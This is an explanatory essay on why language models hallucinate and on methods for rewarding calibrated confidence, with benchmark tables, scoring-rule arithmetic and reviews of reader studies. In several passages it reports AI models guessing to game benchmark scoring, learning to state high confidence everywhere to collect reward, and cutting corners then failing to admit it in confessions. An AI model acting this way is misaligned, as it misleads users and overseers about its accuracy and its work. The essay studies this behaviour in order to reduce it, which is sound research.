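OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a popular chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation. Kalai is one of the company's researchers. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. "I don't know" would have been a better answer, but most tests of AI models would have scored it zero, the same as a wrong title.

Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing gives a higher average score however poor the odds are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models still make things up despite years of work to stop it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting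 ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" probably scores lower than a passable answer with invented facts.

The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors would follow even if that text contained no mistakes. Their proof uses a set of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors. Any language model can classify these statements if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes freely is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. Spelling follows patterns, so the model classifies spellings well and rarely misspells a word. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, no pattern reveals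 it, so the classifier can only guess and is wrong about half the time. A model that states such birthdays will therefore get nearly all of them wrong.

A related theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem uses facts that appear only once because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the text. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them often.

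Later training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but developers compare the resulting models on benchmarks that reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an admission of failure when a search turns up nothing. Research agents often do guess. In a test by Zhan and colleagues, Google's agent never recognised that a question had no answer.

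The argument shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing that incentive causes. Developers also have reasons to resist that incentive, since customers complain about invented facts.

### A price for wrong answers

The remedy is to take points away for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost L points. A model that is right with probability p earns on average

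p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some threshold t, the tester sets this fraction equal to t and solves for L:

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a misprint.) A reader can use the same rule to decide when to act on a claim, with the reader's loss in place of the penalty.

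Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. A newer proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself, so that the model can adjust to it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models from 2025 with 4,326 short factual questions. They also added a simple check in which each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The first answer was kept if they agreed and replaced with "I don't know" if they didn't.

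| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Same, with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors for every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the penalty was stated, the check raised every score.

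The models almost always abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better answering "I don't know" to everything. Someone who tells a research agent to include only claims it is 90% sure of may get fewer guesses, but shouldn't expect 90% of the claims to be right.

### How often leading models guess

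The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The autumn figures in the table come from two of the firm's reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The spring figures come from the website *Live in the Future*.

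| Developer | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4% |

The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences between them mean little. But a range from 4% to 59% is too wide for effort settings to explain, which suggests that frequent guessing is partly a developer's choice. Gemini 4 Carbon also ranked first on the firm's overall index in October, so a model can abstain often and still lead a ranking.

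These rates are easy to misread because they cover only the questions that a model didn't get right. GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right and had a rate of 86% on the other 43%, so it gave about 37 false answers for every 57 right ones, or 0.65 to one. Live in the Future divides 86% by 57% and wrongly concludes that the model gives about 1.5 false answers for every right one.

A low rate of wrong guesses isn't enough to recommend a model, because one that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Suppose two hypothetical models each face 1,000 questions. The bolder model gets 600 right, answers 59% of the rest wrongly (236 errors), and declines the others. The more cautious model gets 450 right, answers 4% of the rest wrongly (22 errors), and declines the others. If a right answer earns one point and errors carry no penalty, the bolder model wins by 150 points. If each error loses one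 point, the cautious model wins by 428 to 364. If each error loses nine points, the bolder model falls to −1,524, while the cautious one still has 252.

In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong when no scoring rule was stated, and it left the other 63.2% unanswered. When the question included a rule that only right answers earned credit, it answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Without the rule, it therefore gave about six fewer right answers and 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That was the better result if a wrong answer did more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer did good. By accuracy alone, though, GPT-5-mini without the rule looked worse than the older o4-mini, which got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong.

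Abstaining can do more harm in a research report. Suppose an agent finds weak evidence that a drug damages the liver and thinks there is a 30% chance that it does. If the agent drops every claim below 90%, it will leave this one out, although the claim may be the most important thing the reader could learn. The agent should report the claim with its probability, which requires training it to state probabilities honestly.

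### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward that a model receives during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever confidence the model states. They had the model state a confidence q with every answer and subtracted the squared gap between q and the outcome:

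reward = o − (q − o)²,

where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single forecast.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is p minus the expected Brier score, (p − q)² + p(1 − p). This simplifies to

p² − (p − q)².

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average. Stating 0.9 earns 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27, and claiming certainty earns only 0.20.

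The p² that remains rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, it could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence. Adding that reward doesn't fix the problem for every scoring rule. If the subtracted term were the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and honestly stated confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so training would favor it.

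Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs for two thirds of the questions, so the model had to detect that evidence was missing. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

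| Training | Accuracy, practised task | Calibration error, practised task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the task the model was trained on, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error with little change in accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

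The last column matters more to readers of research reports, because their questions will seldom resemble the training questions. There the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, although ordinary training did worse than no training. On unfamiliar tasks the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

Even when a model is well calibrated, a reader may not be able to tell which answers to doubt. A separate measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1. The newly trained model scored 0.69 on the practised task and 0.68 on the others. Its confidence was accurate on average over the practised questions, but it still ranked the wrong answer above the right one in nearly a third of such pairs.

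Users often have no calibration figures. *Large language models in healthcare*, a September 2026 review, found that only a minority of studies of medical uses reported calibration. In those that did, models were often overconfident when wrong.

### Confidence for each claim in a long text

A report needs to give a confidence level for each claim, because a single number for the whole text would not distinguish a census figure from a guess about next year. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a small Llama model to do this when it answers from memory. The model first reasons about the question and notes any uncertainty, then lists its claims with a confidence level for each. A program can drop the claims below a chosen threshold before the model writes the final text.

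They first tried a single reward for both correct claims and accurate confidence, much like the one for short answers, but it failed. As training went on, most claims became correct, so the model could earn most of the reward by stating high confidence everywhere. About 95% of its confidence scores were eventually above 0.9, though only 82% to 84% of its claims were right. Each training step also compared whole responses that made different claims, and differences in how many claims were right outweighed differences in how accurate the confidence was.

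Liu and Wang therefore separated the two goals. They made pairs of responses with identical claims, corrected the stated confidence in one response from each pair, and trained the model to prefer the corrected version. They then rewarded the model for correct claims, but excluded the words and numbers that expressed confidence from this reward.

The model's claims became more accurate. On FactBench, a set of ordinary requests for information, 84.4% of its claims were correct, compared with 77.1% for an earlier training method that rewarded accuracy, relevance and detail. On biographies, the figures were 65.9% and 47.1%. Its confidence scores improved much less. The AUROC on FactBench was 0.667, so a randomly chosen false claim would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen true one about a third of the time. On biographies, calibration error rose from 0.124 for the original model to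 0.189.

A rough calculation shows that an AUROC of 0.667 is little help for filtering. If the confidences of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that removes a fifth of the true claims will remove about two fifths of the false ones. In a report with 150 claims, 23 of them false, the filter would throw out about 25 true claims and nine false ones, and the error rate would fall only from about 15% to 12%. The confidences would be more useful for deciding which claims to check first, because starting with the least confident claims doesn't throw out any true ones.

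### Learning from the spread of a model's own answers

The chatbot's three different titles for one dissertation were a sign that it was uncertain. Researchers have long measured uncertainty by asking a model the same question many times and checking how much the answers vary. Doing this for every claim takes a lot of compute, so Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, did it only during training and taught the model to predict the result.

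1. The model answers each training question several times. A program converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how similar they are.
2. From these similarities the program computes an entropy, −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, scaled to add up to 1. If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If all ten are unrelated, it is ln 10, or about 2.3.
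3. Entropy isn't a probability, so the researchers use questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts it into the chance that an answer is wrong.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for stating an uncertainty close to that value.

Without this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a calibration error of 42% on general-knowledge questions. The method lowered it to 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a reward based on the Brier score alone. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the method's error was 3.15%, while the Brier reward left it at 33%. One possible reason is that a single outcome only marks an answer as right or wrong, while the spread gives the model a graded target for every question. The two methods ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, so the gain was in how closely the level of confidence matched accuracy.

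This result is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and three sets of short questions. The method also misses errors that a model makes consistently. An agent that rewrote the Space Force report ten times from the same faulty notes would probably repeat the invented plan every time. The spread would be close to zero, so the claim would look safe.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) pursue a different goal, which they call faithful calibration. They want the confidence in a model's wording to match its internal confidence, again estimated from how consistently it gives the same answer, so a model whose answers keep changing shouldn't write "certainly".

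The method asks the model to give a confidence for each sentence and to predict how many of these confidences will match the model's consistency. Responses with better than average matches count for more in training if this prediction was accurate. If the model predicts that 90% will match and only 50% do, such a response gets a weight of 1.84 instead of the maximum of 2. Another model then turns the confidences into ordinary phrases that suit the audience, such as "probably".

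The researchers trained the models on questions about little-known facts and tested them on ten collections of questions, including mathematics. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a Llama model's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and a Qwen model's from 0.54 to 0.83. After the rewriting into words, they scored 0.82 and 0.83. With a prompt designed to improve its hedging, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. So a leading model's "probably" may be a poor guide even to how consistent its own answers are, and fairly small models can learn to do better.

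A faithful model can still be wrong. If it gives the same false date every time, "certainly" is the faithful wording. A reader of a policy report cares whether the claim is true, so faithfulness helps only to the extent that the model's consistent answers are more likely to be true.

### Having models report their own failures

A model may also take a shortcut unrelated to uncertainty about a fact, such as skipping half of the sources it was told to read. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for revealing such shortcuts. The model answers as usual, then receives a separate instruction to write a "confession". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the confession covers how well the model followed explicit and implicit instructions, whether it cut corners, and what it was uncertain about.

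The training reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Boaz Barak and three OpenAI colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and collect a reward, while keeping whatever it gained from the bad behaviour. They expect the reward for honesty to be harder to exploit than the reward for the main task.

OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to admit must be higher.

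A confession could be very useful in a research report. It might list the papers for which the agent read only the abstract, the figures it took from a search summary, and the conditions in the request that it dropped. Much of this could be checked against the agent's log. But a confession can only cover failures that the model can detect. The agent that wrote the final Space Force sentence had followed its notes accurately, so it had no failure of its own to report. An agent that never found the two larger blood pressure trials can't report that it left them out.

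### What confidence in each claim leaves out

Even if the confidence given for every claim were perfectly calibrated, a reader still wouldn't know how far to trust the conclusion. In the invented report on the blood pressure app, an agent could correctly assign 99% confidence to each of the first three sentences. The recommendation would still be bad, because the report omits the evidence against it and so gives no confidence level for that evidence.

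Errors that many claims share cause a different problem. Suppose a report has 100 claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 90%. On average ten will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the number will nearly always be between 4 and 16. But if all 100 claims come from one database that has a 10% chance of being unsound, then either none of them is wrong or all of them are. Calibration can be perfect in both cases, since over many such reports 90% of the claims prove true. In general, if the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their number among n claims is

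√[n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)],

where p is the confidence in each claim. For 100 claims at 90%, this is 3 when ρ is 0 and almost 17 when ρ is 0.3.

The shared source also changes how likely the conclusion is to hold. If a recommendation needs ten of these claims to be true, the chance that they all are is 35% when their errors are independent and 90% when they all depend on the one database. A reader who sees only ten confidences of 90% can't tell which figure applies.

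A useful statement about a whole report would therefore need several things besides the confidence in each claim.

1. A probability for the conclusion itself, worded precisely enough for an event or a later study to settle it.
2. The assumptions behind the conclusion, and the groups of claims that would fail together.
3. An account of the search, including what the agent looked for and didn't find, and what it couldn't open.
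4. The chance that more research would reverse the conclusion.

For the blood pressure app, such a statement might read as follows, again with invented numbers:

> There is a 25% chance that the app lowers systolic pressure by at least 3 points after a year in patients over 60. All eleven publications describe the same eight-week trial. We searched two databases for longer trials and found none. There is a 50% chance that a specialist with a week to spend would find evidence that changes this recommendation.

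The last sentence could be tested even on questions that no future event will settle. An organisation could give 100 reports to specialists and check whether they overturn about half of the recommendations that were given a 50% chance of reversal. This would be expensive, because 100 reports would take 2,000 hours or more at the pace of the *DeepFact* specialists. The test would also measure agreement with specialists, who can miss the same errors as the agent. If developers used it as a training reward, agents might learn what specialists tend to accept, as models have done with AI checkers.

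### Do readers respond to stated uncertainty?

Calibrated confidence helps only if readers adjust their beliefs to it, and whether they do seems to depend on the wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, as in "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Research agents usually write impersonally, so the hedges in their reports may be less effective.

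Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that readers can use such wording to judge a model's answers. If length has the same effect in reports that run to thousands of words, readers may trust those reports too much.

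Readers may not reward the most honest wording, though. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play a word-guessing game with an AI assistant that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. People trusted the assistant most, were most satisfied and performed best when it expressed medium uncertainty. A developer who wants satisfied customers could therefore decide to make the assistant sound mildly unsure about everything, but then readers couldn't tell which claims to doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the people whose preferences are used to train models tend to mark down text that expresses uncertainty. Training on those preferences would remove some of the hedges that readers need.

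Agarwal and colleagues found in a fact-checking experiment that an AI's stated confidence also affects how hard people work. It is sensible to make less effort when the AI is confident, provided that its confidence is accurate, but an overconfident AI draws people's attention away from claims that need checking.

Most of the newest training methods have not yet reached this stage of testing. Liu and colleagues had people compare their hedged texts with those of an earlier method, and the raters preferred the new texts at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. The comparison doesn't show whether the hedges would have made anyone believe a doubtful sentence less.

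Developers can reward a model directly for its effect on readers' beliefs. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small Llama model when a reader of its text could give well-calibrated answers to related questions. Other models simulated the readers during training, but the improvement also appeared in tests with people. This approach suits reports better than scoring each sentence, because a text that leaves out important evidence or makes a weak case sound strong will lead readers to wrong answers and lose reward. It still needs questions with known answers, so for a recommendation on school reform, a developer would first have to find a related question that can be settled.
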